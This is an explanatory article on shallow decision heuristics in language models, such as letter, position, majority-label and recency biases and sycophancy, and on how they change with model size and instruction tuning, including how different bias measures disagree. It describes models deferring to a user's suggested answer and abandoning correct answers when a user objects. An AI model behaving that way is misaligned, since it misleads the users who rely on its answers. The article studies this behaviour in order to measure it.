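# How shallow decision heuristics in language models change with scale and instruction tuning

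## Shallow heuristics, model size and instruction tuning explained

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. When the text is a multiple-choice question, the answer the model rates most probable can depend on the content of the options. It can also depend on features unrelated to that content, such as the letter in front of an option, its place in the list, the answers to other questions earlier in the prompt, or a remark from the user. A shallow heuristic is a rule that picks an answer from such a surface feature. Researchers have looked for these rules in models with 124 million parameters and in models with more than a trillion, both before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

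MMLU, a test that spans 57 subjects and serves as a common yardstick for language models, contains a question about a simple electronic memory, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, use as their example. In plainer words it runs:

> Which combination of signals must never reach an SR latch made of NOR gates?
>
> A. neither S nor R
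> B. R alone
> C. S alone
> D. both S and R

A signal on S stores a 1 and a signal on R stores a 0. The two conflict, so the answer is D.

A model can produce a letter without using any of this. If it favours the token "A" regardless of the text that follows, it answers A. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) traced this habit inside the GPT-2 models. If the model favours the last option in the list, it answers D. If the prompt opens with five solved questions and three of them have the answer C, a model that follows the most common label answers C. If the user has written "I think the answer is B", a model that goes along with the user will answer B.

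The model that always takes the last option gets this question right, so one correct answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it. To learn more, experimenters have to put the correct option under another letter, reorder the examples or change the user's suggestion. Even then, some heuristics are hard to tell apart. A preference for the letter D (letter bias) and a preference for the fourth option (list-position bias) look identical in an ordinary prompt, because D always labels the fourth option. The term option-order bias covers both. Zheng and colleagues separate the two by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the third option, or by deleting the letters.

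### How a prompt becomes an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For the next position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. To set the model a test, an experimenter ends the prompt with "Answer:" and looks up the logits of A, B, C and D at that point. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, follow this procedure. They turn the four logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

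$$p(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}},$$

where $z_A$ is the logit of A, and they take the most probable letter as the model's answer.

Suppose the latch question yields logits of 2 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 3 for D. The probabilities are then about 24, 9, 3 and 64 per cent, and the model answers D. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two letters. D's logit is 2 higher than B's, which makes D about 7.4 times as probable. If a remark from the user raises B's logit by 1.5, the probabilities shift considerably but the model still answers D. This is one reason why counts of changed answers and measurements of logits can disagree.

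The latch question on its own is a zero-shot prompt. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) divides a few-shot prompt into a format, a set of examples and the order of those examples. In its illustration, which uses film reviews, "Subpar acting" is labelled Negative, "Beautiful film" is labelled Positive, and the model has to label "Amazing". The examples give the model more text to predict from but don't change its parameters.

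The labelled examples in a prompt show what the task is, but they also contain incidental facts, such as how many of them are positive. Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that occurs most often among the examples. This preference can help if, say, four in five films get good reviews, because Positive is then the better guess for an ambiguous review. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad reviews, it only lowers accuracy.

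### What "recency" and "sycophancy" cover

The word "recency" refers to three different tendencies in this literature. Zhao and colleagues use it for a model's tendency to repeat the label of the last examples in a prompt. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to answer options, where a model may favour the last one listed because it is the most recent in the prompt. In long prompts, the word refers to a model's tendency to draw more on the last document than on earlier ones. These tendencies can favour different answers in the same prompt. For example, the last example might have the answer C, the last option might be D, and an encyclopedia passage just before the question might support A.

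*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines position bias broadly enough to cover both answer options and passages. A prompt contains a query and K segments, one of which holds the answer, and a model has a position bias if its accuracy depends on where that segment stands among the K. The two cases differ in that options are short and sit next to the question, whereas passages are long, independent of one another and, in these experiments, placed before the question. Unequal use of passages is context-position bias, and a model without option-order bias may still have it.

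Sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, also needs to be divided into types. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separates opinions from facts. A user who asks for advice on decorating a room may reasonably want an answer that suits their taste, but taste is irrelevant to a factual question such as the one about the latch.

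Another distinction is timing. Deference means moving toward an answer that the prompt attributes to the user or another source, as when "I think the answer is B" appears above the question. Capitulation means dropping an answer the model has already given after the user objects. For example, the model answers D, the user replies that this doesn't seem right, and the model abandons D. The user doesn't have to suggest another answer or give a reason.

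Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure deference and capitulation within one conversation. In their example, a person has baked cookies with peanuts for a friend who has a deadly nut allergy. The experimenters write the assistant's first verdict, such as "wrong", so that every model starts from the same answer. The user then gives an opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai measure deference by comparing the second verdicts after the user calls the act acceptable with those after the user calls it wrong. They measure capitulation by comparing the second verdicts after an opposing opinion with those after a neutral remark, because models also abandon verdicts when nobody has objected. Yao and colleagues instead report how often a model abandons its own correct answer. The two papers disagree on whether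 capitulation usually exists before post-training.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with another question, as exam papers do. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, and the instruction-tuned model is the assistant they release at the end. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a complete post-training recipe, with data and intermediate models, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

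Supervised fine-tuning comes first. It still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good responses. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts at this stage.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the other. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people will like, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Lambert and colleagues used, learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward model (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The usual explanation of sycophancy is that either method will teach a model to agree if the judges behind the comparisons like agreement.

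The last stage of training in Tülu 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the model's response answers a maths problem correctly or follows an instruction about the form of a text. The model receives a reward only if the response is correct, so it gets none for agreeing with a user who has a sum wrong.

A comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version combines the effects of these stages. To separate them, researchers need the intermediate models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released these in *Olmo 3* for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with several branches from the same base. The Think branch writes out its reasoning before it answers, the Instruct branch answers directly, and the RL-Zero branch goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Even the "base" category is not clear-cut, because the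 developers deliberately mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into a 100-billion-token middle stage of the base model's training, before any post-training.

The prompt format can also interfere with the test. Assistants normally take prompts in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's and assistant's turns, while base models ordinarily take plain text. Yao and colleagues therefore present each question both as continuous plain text and in chat format. The chat version puts the question in the user's turn and starts the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so that the researchers read the logits after the same word in both versions.

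### What changes with size

Scale here means the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model with more parameters can have more layers, more components in each layer, or wider layers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the figures for a model family that often appears in studies of these biases. The scores are for the base models, with five examples in the prompt.

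| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Heads in all | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 16 | 448 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16 | 448 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 | 1,152 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 | 64 | 6,016 | 87.8 |

The largest model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active at a time. A chart of bias against size will look different depending on whether it plots total or active parameters.

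The Qwen team trained every size on roughly 36 trillion tokens, so comparing the base models isolates the effect of size fairly well. However, only the 32- and 235-billion-parameter assistants went through the full post-training sequence. The team distilled the smaller ones, training them first on the outputs of larger models and then to match a larger model's logits. A difference between the 1.7-billion-parameter assistant and the largest one could therefore come from size, post-training or both, and a bias in the small model may have come from the larger models used to train it.

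### Attention heads, MLP layers and circuits

Inside the network, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that the layers update in turn. Li and Gao write the update for one token at layer $\ell$ as

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell},$$

where $a^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m^{\ell}$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. At "Answer:", for instance, a head could bring forward the "B" from the user's remark. An MLP layer works on one token's vector at a time, and researchers often treat it as a memory: certain patterns in the vector cause it to add certain stored vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits.

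Because the contributions add up, a researcher can estimate how much a single head or MLP layer raises the logit of A over that of D. Confirming the estimate requires an intervention, in which the researcher removes a component's output, or replaces it with the output from another prompt, and observes whether the answer changes. A circuit is a set of components that such interventions have shown to produce a behaviour together.

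### Three things that could happen to a bias

Suppose a small model answers A too often and a model a hundred times larger does not. The bias may have faded, so that the larger model's logits contain little or no bonus for A, even on questions where no option has much support. It may have changed form, so that the larger model favours a different letter, or ignores letters and follows the user's opinion instead. Or the bonus may be as large as ever but harder to detect. In the example above, D led A by 1, so a further 1.5 for A would have changed the answer. If the larger model puts D ahead by 6, the same 1.5 doesn't change the answer, though it could still decide a question on which the model has no firm answer.

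The same three possibilities apply to post-training, and its effects may differ with model size. De Marez and colleagues report that instruction tuning can make small models easier to mislead but usually makes large ones harder to mislead.

Whether a bias fades, persists unseen or changes form as models grow matters to people who study circuits, because they work mostly on small models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) attributes this habit to a belief that larger networks spread their computation over more components and so are harder to analyse. GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in Li and Gao's study, has 124 million parameters. DeepSeek-V4, which Li and colleagues tested, has 1.6 trillion, about 13,000 times as many. If a bias fades with size, a circuit found in the small model explains behaviour that the large model no longer shows. If the bias persists unseen, the small model may be the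 best place to study it, since the behaviour is still visible there. If the bias changes form, which is the worst case for circuit research, the small model's circuit would direct researchers to the wrong parts of the large one.

Comparing circuits across models is difficult because a head in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses what it would mean for two circuits in different networks to be the same. An answer would be useful in practice, since searching a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses circuits from smaller models to predict those of larger ones, with partial success that weakens as the gap in size grows. Sometimes the small model has nothing to transfer. *A Capitulation Direction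 Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a pattern in the token vectors that helps produce capitulation, but no usable version of it in models below 7 billion parameters.

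## How the biases are measured and why the measures can disagree

The easiest sign of a bias to count is a changed answer, such as when a model answers D on its own but B after the user suggests B. Most studies of sycophancy report how often this happens. This rate depends on how strongly the suggestion affects the model and how strongly the model favored its original answer beforehand. Model size and post-training can change either one.

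### Margin, push and flip

Take a question with one true and one false option. De Marez and colleagues define the model's margin as the log-odds of the true answer against the false one when the prompt contains no cue:

$$S_0 = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false}).$$

With the cue in the prompt, the same difference takes a new value, $S$. The push is the part of the margin that the cue removed, $S_0 - S$. The model keeps the true answer as long as $S$ is above zero, so an answer that was right at first flips only when

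$$\text{push} > S_0.$$

With two options, a margin $S$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-S})$ for the true answer. For example, a model with a margin of 1.0 gives the true answer a probability of 73 per cent. If a cue lowers the margin by 1.5, to −0.5, the probability falls to 38 per cent and the model switches to the false answer. A second model starts with a margin of 6.0, or 99.8 per cent. The same cue lowers its margin by 3.0, twice as much, but the model still chooses the true answer, with a margin of 3.0 and a probability of 95 per cent.

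A count of flips ranks the second model as the more resistant, while the push shows that the user's remark had more influence on it. Someone who only wants right answers should prefer the second model. Someone who wants to know whether training has reduced a model's tendency to defer needs the push as well. De Marez and colleagues therefore split the difference between two models under the same cue into two parts:

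$$S^{(2)} - S^{(1)} = \left(S_0^{(2)} - S_0^{(1)}\right) - \left(\text{push}^{(2)} - \text{push}^{(1)}\right).$$

In the example, the second model ends up 3.5 ahead. It gains 5.0 from its larger margin and loses 1.5 to the larger push.

Yao and colleagues point out that with four options, a flip to the suggested answer still requires a push at least as large as the margin, but a push of that size doesn't guarantee the flip, because a third option may score highest.

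The flip rate can also stay the same when margins change a lot. Suppose a cue lowers the margin by 1 on each of 100 questions, ten with a margin of 0.5 and ninety with a margin of 8. The flip rate is 10 per cent. If training raises the ninety larger margins to 12, the average margin grows by 3.6 but the flip rate is still 10 per cent, because only questions with margins below 1 can flip. De Marez and colleagues found a similar pattern among the base models they tested. Flip rates showed no clear trend with size, although the larger model had the higher margin under the cue in 81 per cent of paired comparisons.

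The two kinds of measure sometimes disagree in direction. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) compared shifts in probability with counts of changed answers. The two measures agreed in direction in all six comparisons about content but disagreed in four of the six about location. Using the margin instead of the raw probability didn't resolve the disagreements.

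Deference doesn't explain all of a model's shift toward a suggested answer, either. Yao and colleagues ran a control in which the prompt said only "One of the listed options is B". Depending on the model, this sentence produced between half and all of the shift caused by a professor's statement that the answer was B. Mentioning a letter in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce it, so an experimenter has to subtract this effect before attributing the rest to the source.

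To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues rank the questions each model gets right by margin, divide them into fifths, and compare push and flip rate at similar margins. Push can't be calculated when the pressure names no rival answer, as in "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", so only the share of abandoned answers can be compared in those cases.

### Three measures of option-order bias

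A preference for a letter or a place in the list needs no extra sentence in the prompt, so experimenters expose it by moving the options around. The simplest measure is the accuracy spread. Li and colleagues put the correct option at A for every question in a test, then at B, and so on, and take the difference between the best and the worst result:

$$\Delta = \max_k \text{accuracy}_k - \min_k \text{accuracy}_k.$$

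A model that scores 70, 62, 58 and 60 per cent at the four positions has a spread of 12 points. The same formula measures context-position bias if $k$ is the position of the relevant passage in a long prompt.

The other two measures require no knowledge of the right answers. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter. The flip rate is then

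$$F = \frac{\text{number of questions on which the chosen option changes}}{\text{number of questions}}.$$

"Flip" has a looser meaning here than it does for a user's suggestion, because a change to any other option counts. Options are identified by their text, not their letter. For example, one test question was what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, answered A under all four rotations of the options, in which A stood in turn for heat, electrical, solar and light. It was right once and chose a different option each time, so the question counts as a flip.

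Testing only four rotations misses some flips. In the models that Ok and colleagues also tested on all 24 possible orders, the average flip rate was 38 per cent with rotations and 47 per cent with every order, though the ranking of the models was almost identical.

The third measure is the pooled standard deviation (pooled SD), which describes how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters across the whole test. If $f_r$ is the share of all answers that carry letter $r$, and there are $K$ options, then

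$$\text{pooled SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r}\left(f_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2}.$$

Ok and colleagues proved that this score is a product of two quantities. When a model sticks to the same option through all the rotations, that option passes through every letter once, so the question adds equally to A, B, C and D. Only questions that flip can make the totals uneven. Writing $g_r$ for the share of answers on letter $r$ among those questions alone gives

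$$f_r = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g_r,$$

and subtracting $1/K$ from both sides leads to

$$\text{pooled SD} = F \times \text{SD}(g).$$

The second factor is the positional skew: how strongly the model leans toward particular letters on the questions where its answer changes.

Ok and colleagues construct two models to show what the pooled score can hide. Model X often changes its answer but leans only slightly toward A, while Model Y rarely changes its answer but mostly answers A when it does. The numbers below are one example that fits this description.

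| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 60% | 10% |
| Share of A among answers to those questions | 35% | 85% |
| Positional skew | 0.058 | 0.346 |
| Share of A among all answers | 31% | 31% |
| Pooled SD | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Both models answer A 31 per cent of the time and each other letter 23 per cent of the time, so they get the same pooled score. But the order of the options affects most of X's answers and few of Y's. This also happens with real models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the logic test LogiQA had nearly the same pooled SD, although one had a high flip rate and low skew and the other had the reverse.

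Ok and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on individual tests. In about one in six of the comparisons where both measures clearly changed, the pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions. In most of these cases, the tuned model flipped less, but its remaining flips were more lopsided. Tuning would therefore appear to worsen option-order bias if only the pooled SD were reported, and to reduce it if only the flip rate were reported.

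Two corrections for option-order bias had the same effect on one measure but different effects on another. One method, from Zheng and colleagues, estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out. The other asks each question a second time with the options reversed and combines the probabilities. On tests with at least three options, each method reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct option from 0.064 to 0.036. But dividing out the preference left the flip rate almost unchanged, because about as many questions started to flip as stopped. With the reversal, 16 per cent of all questions stopped flipping and only 1 per cent started. About two in five of the questions that stopped ended up with a consistently wrong answer, so a lower flip rate does not necessarily mean better answers.

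### Two measures of label bias

In a classification task the answers are labels such as "yes" and "no", which keep their meaning from one question to the next. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measure label bias in two ways. The first is the relative standard deviation of accuracy (RSD). If $\text{acc}_i$ is the accuracy on questions whose right label is $i$, $\text{acc}$ is the overall accuracy and there are $n$ labels,

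$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{acc}_i-\text{acc})^2}.$$

The second, BiasScore, uses probabilities. With $\bar p(y)$ as the average probability that the model gives label $y$,

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|\bar p(y)-\frac{1}{n}\right|.$$

Reif and Schwartz average first within each group of questions that share a correct label and then across the groups, so a test whose correct answers are mostly "yes" doesn't make a model look biased.

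BiasScore can miss a severe bias. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 55 per cent on every question has a BiasScore of only 0.05. But it always answers "yes", so it gets every "yes" question right and every "no" question wrong, and its RSD is 1.0. RSD can miss a bias in the probabilities when the model's answers are all correct. For example, a model that assigns "yes" 95 per cent when the correct answer is "yes" and 45 per cent when it is "no" answers every question correctly, so its RSD is zero. Yet its average probability for "yes" is 70 per cent, which gives a BiasScore of 0.20, and this bias could lead it to answer "yes" wrongly on harder questions. In the Llama 2 models that Reif and Schwartz tested, the two measures often moved in opposite directions with model size and instruction tuning.

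### Larger models are more accurate

Accuracy alone restricts how much bias a test can detect. Each question that flips under reordering receives at least one wrong answer among its $K$ versions. If $A$ is the accuracy over all versions, it follows that

$$F \le K(1-A).$$

On a four-option test, a model with 95 per cent accuracy can flip on at most 20 per cent of questions, and its accuracy spread can't exceed 20 points. At 75 per cent accuracy or below, neither limit applies.

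Across 41 models and 12 tests, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. The limit doesn't fully explain this, because the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where it imposed no restriction. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. The threshold model predicts this, because a fixed preference for A changes the answer only where the margin is small. If larger models have bigger margins, a falling flip rate is weak evidence that the preference has faded. The positional skew is a better measure of the preference, and its correlation with accuracy was only −0.33.

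RSD also depends on accuracy, because it is the standard deviation between labels divided by accuracy. A standard deviation of 10 points gives an RSD of 0.20 for a model with 50 per cent accuracy and 0.125 for one with 80 per cent. Reif and Schwartz divide by accuracy so that they can compare easy tasks with hard ones, but this means RSD can fall as models get larger and more accurate, even if the gap between labels stays the same.

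Sycophancy experiments test whether a model abandons a correct answer, so researchers keep only the questions it gets right without the cue. A large model gets more questions right than a small one, and the extra questions are probably harder, with smaller margins. To compare models on the same questions, De Marez and colleagues separate margin from push only on items where both models initially preferred the truth.

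### Instruction-tuned models have larger logits

Instruction tuning tends to widen the margins between logits. In the models De Marez and colleagues tested, these margins varied 3.9 times as much from question to question after tuning as before.

Suppose training multiplied every logit by four. In the worked example, the first model's margin would rise from 1.0 to 4.0, and the push it receives would rise from 1.5 to 6.0. Its answer would still flip, as would every other answer that flipped before. Yet the model would be four times as firm when measured by its margin and four times as easy to push when measured by the size of the push. A larger margin protects an answer only if the push has grown by less.

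De Marez and colleagues therefore also divide each push by the standard deviation of the model's own margins. In raw logits, tuned models appeared to lose 2.67 more than base models under the same cue, but after the division, they could no longer distinguish the difference from zero. Raw logits are still the right unit for explaining why a particular answer flipped, while the divided version better tests whether tuning made a model more suggestible for its level of confidence. Yao and colleagues compare models at equal margins, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, since a margin of 4 could be among the largest for a base model and among the smallest for its tuned version.

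BiasScore has the same problem. If the logits of the model that always gives "yes" a probability of 55 per cent are multiplied by four, that probability rises to 69 per cent and the BiasScore rises from 0.05 to 0.19, although the model still answers "yes" to every question. Flip rates, RSD and the accuracy spread use only the top answer, so multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change them.

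### The top letter may not be the written answer

Many of these measurements treat the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers originally did this because base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were often impossible to interpret. An assistant, however, may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer, so the letter that ranks first at the start of its response can differ from the one it later writes.

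Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token probabilities with written answers on MMLU. They told Meta's Llama 2 chat models to give a single letter and used a trained classifier to identify the option given in each written response.

| Llama 2 chat model | Top letter differs from written answer | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, top letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
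| 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The measurement error shrinks as models get larger, so it distorts the trend as well as the individual scores. The 70-billion-parameter model is 14.6 points more accurate than the smallest model when scored by written answers, and 19.0 points more accurate when scored by top letters. Part of an apparent gain from scale may therefore come from the measurement method suiting larger models better.

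The choice of readout can also create or exaggerate a bias. When Wang and colleagues added a formatting example that ended in "Answer: C" to a set of opinion questions, C was the 70B model's top letter about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were more evenly distributed. In five of the six models they tested, written answers also changed less than top letters when the researchers shuffled the options. Refusals may explain some of that stability, because a model that refuses every version of a question counts as consistent, and the 7B model declined about half of the opinion questions.

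Researchers also often rescale the probabilities of the letters to add up to 100 per cent. If A has a probability of 0.6 per cent, B has 0.4 per cent and the rest belongs to words like "The", rescaling produces a 60 to 40 preference for A, even though the model had only a 1 per cent chance of naming a letter next. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) adds that when a model reasons in writing first, neither the rescaled nor the original probabilities give the probability of its final answer.

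The most probable letter can belong to a different task. In *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked for a forecast about its readers, with five numbers to choose from. The most probable next token was A, an answer to the quoted question. Three Qwen3 models stopped answering that question when the experimenters deleted the instruction at the end of the quotation.

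Careful prompts avoid much of the disagreement between a model's logits and its written answer. Yao and colleagues asked for a single letter, read the logits, and then let each model continue writing. For most models, the written letter matched the letter with the highest logit in more than 98 per cent of cases. The main exception was the Mistral base model, which wrote no letter in up to a tenth of cases on the four-option tests. The check covers only the first letter a model writes, so it can't show whether a longer response would reach the same conclusion.

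When a model writes out its answers by picking words at random according to their probabilities, the answers can vary by chance. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models from OpenAI the same MMLU questions twice in the same order. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 17 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent when the order changed. For the other two models, reordering made no clear difference beyond this noise. The flip rate of a model that picks its words at random therefore needs to be compared with how often its answers change when the identical prompt is repeated.

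Chat format can make base models harder to measure. When Yao and colleagues put a question and a suggested answer into a single chat turn, all four of their base models still wrote the top-ranked letter in at least 89 per cent of cases. In the conversation tests, however, the OLMo 2 base model stopped giving a letter in the second turn, so the researchers left it out. A model that rarely gives a right answer in the required form also has few right answers that a cue can change. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 flips in the Llama 3.1 8B base model and about 5,950 in its instruction-tuned version across seven kinds of cue. Comparing the two models' resistance requires dividing each total by the number of questions that model answered correctly without the cue.

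## Preferring an answer for its letter or its place in the list

In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, scored 74.2 per cent on MMLU when every correct answer was at C and 60.9 per cent when every correct answer was at D. Developers have since replaced the models that Zheng and colleagues tested this way, so the scores are of historical interest. The follow-up experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of the letters from the effect of the options' order. The later studies below keep the letters in alphabetical order, so they can't distinguish a preference for D from a preference for the fourth option.

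### Shuffling and deleting the letters

The first experiment shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C and each letter appeared in every place over a whole test. A preference for the fourth place would then no longer favour any one letter, so if GPT-3.5 had preferred only certain places, its accuracy should have become about equal for all four letters. The second experiment deleted the letters and had the model write out the text of its chosen option, so only a preference for place could remain.

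Zheng and colleagues measured unevenness as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters (or places) of the correct answer. The table gives this standard deviation in percentage points for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science.

| Version of the test | Unevenness, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU (%) | Unevenness, ARC | Accuracy, ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
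| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters deleted | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling the letters changed little and deleting them removed most of the unevenness, so GPT-3.5's bias was mainly towards particular letters. Using other labels did not eliminate the bias. Unevenness on MMLU was 3.8 with the digits 1 to 4, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. It was 6.1 when the prompt told the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias.

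Deletion also helped most of the other models, lowering unevenness on MMLU by 6.4 points on average across all 20. Unevenness fell from 17.4 to 2.6 in the first 13-billion-parameter Llama model but only from 8.5 to 7.0 in the 30-billion-parameter version, and it rose from 7.5 to 9.6 in Llama 2 13B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 13B's letter and position preferences had been offsetting each other. A model biased toward both the letter A and the last option will look fairly balanced as long as A always comes first.

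For these open models, deleting the option letters changed the scoring method as well as the prompt. Without letters to compare, the researchers scored each option by the probability of its full text, adjusted for length, so some of the improvement may come from the scoring. The GPT-3.5 result is easier to interpret because that model wrote its answer in both versions.

Researchers still disagree about which positions and letters models favour. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conflicting findings. One group found a preference for A in 43 models that persisted when the options were in random order, while another reported a preference for the last option. The disagreement is less surprising if preferences differ from model to model. Zheng and colleagues found that a model tends to favour similar letters across subjects, but models of different sizes from one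 family, trained on the same data, show no common pattern.

### Why close questions are the vulnerable ones

Zheng and colleagues' method for correcting the bias assumes that a model's probability for a letter is the product of two things, its liking for the letter and its belief in the option behind it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum. If $c$ is the support an option gets from its content and $b$ is the bonus its letter carries, the log-odds between two letters are

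$$\log \frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = (c_i - c_j) + (b_i - b_j).$$

Suppose a model gives the option at A a bonus 0.8 larger than the option at D. If the option at D leads by 3 on content, the model answers D, with a lead of 2.2. If it leads by only 0.3, the model answers A. Swapping the options in this second case gives the better one the larger bonus, and it wins by 1.1. The order of these two options therefore determines which one the model chooses only when their content scores differ by less than 0.8.

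A small preference for one letter can be enough to make a model choose it every time, as when Phi-3-mini answered A in every rotation of the radiator question. In the three rotations where the correct answer, "heat", was not at A, Ok and colleagues recorded 56 per cent for A and 44 per cent for the correct letter twice, and 68 and 32 per cent once. In log-odds, A led by about 0.24 and 0.75 respectively.

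Ok and colleagues also checked the pattern across their 41 open models. When a question whose answer flips under reordering is paired at random with one whose answer doesn't, the flipping question has the smaller gap between its two leading letters about 85 per cent of the time. Difficulty may explain part of this, since models tend to be both unsure and wrong on hard questions, but the figure was still 76 per cent among questions that a model got wrong in every order. The answers changed by Zheng and colleagues' correction are also consistent with a link between uncertainty and flipping. The model had usually given its original answer a low probability, and the replacement was typically one of its top two. These results don't prove that uncertainty causes the flips, and Ok and colleagues leave that question open.

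### Tuning made the bias smaller in one Llama 2 model and larger in another

Zheng and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, each as a base model and as a chat model. The table shows the unevenness in percentage points when the prompt labels the options with ordinary letters and includes no examples. CommonsenseQA is a five-option test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
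|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 23.0 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| 13B base | 7.5 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| 70B base | 4.1 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 7B chat | 13.5 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| 13B chat | 14.3 | 13.7 | 9.8 |
| 70B chat | 12.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 |

The bias falls steeply with size among the base models on every test, but it hardly falls among the chat models on MMLU. The apparent effect of post-training therefore depends on the model size and the test. At 7B, the chat model is less biased than the base model. At 70B, the chat model is three times as biased as the base model on MMLU, but less biased on CommonsenseQA.

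Part of this may be an artefact of taking the most probable letter as the model's answer, since these chat models often write a different answer. But that mismatch is smallest in the 70B model, so it doesn't easily explain why tuning looks worst in that model on MMLU.

Tuning can also change which letter a model favours. The base version of Falcon 40B scored highest on MMLU, at 64.8 per cent, when the correct answers were placed at C. The instruction-tuned version scored highest, at 69.1 per cent, when they were at D, and only 38.3 per cent when they were at A. Unevenness rose from 6.7 in the base version to 12.4 in the tuned one, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 52 per cent.

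### From 1.7 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion

Li and colleagues repeated the moving-answer test on newer and much larger models. They used about 14,000 MMLU questions, gave the models no examples, and asked them to answer without written reasoning. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst letter.

| Model | Total parameters | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
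| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 3.6 |

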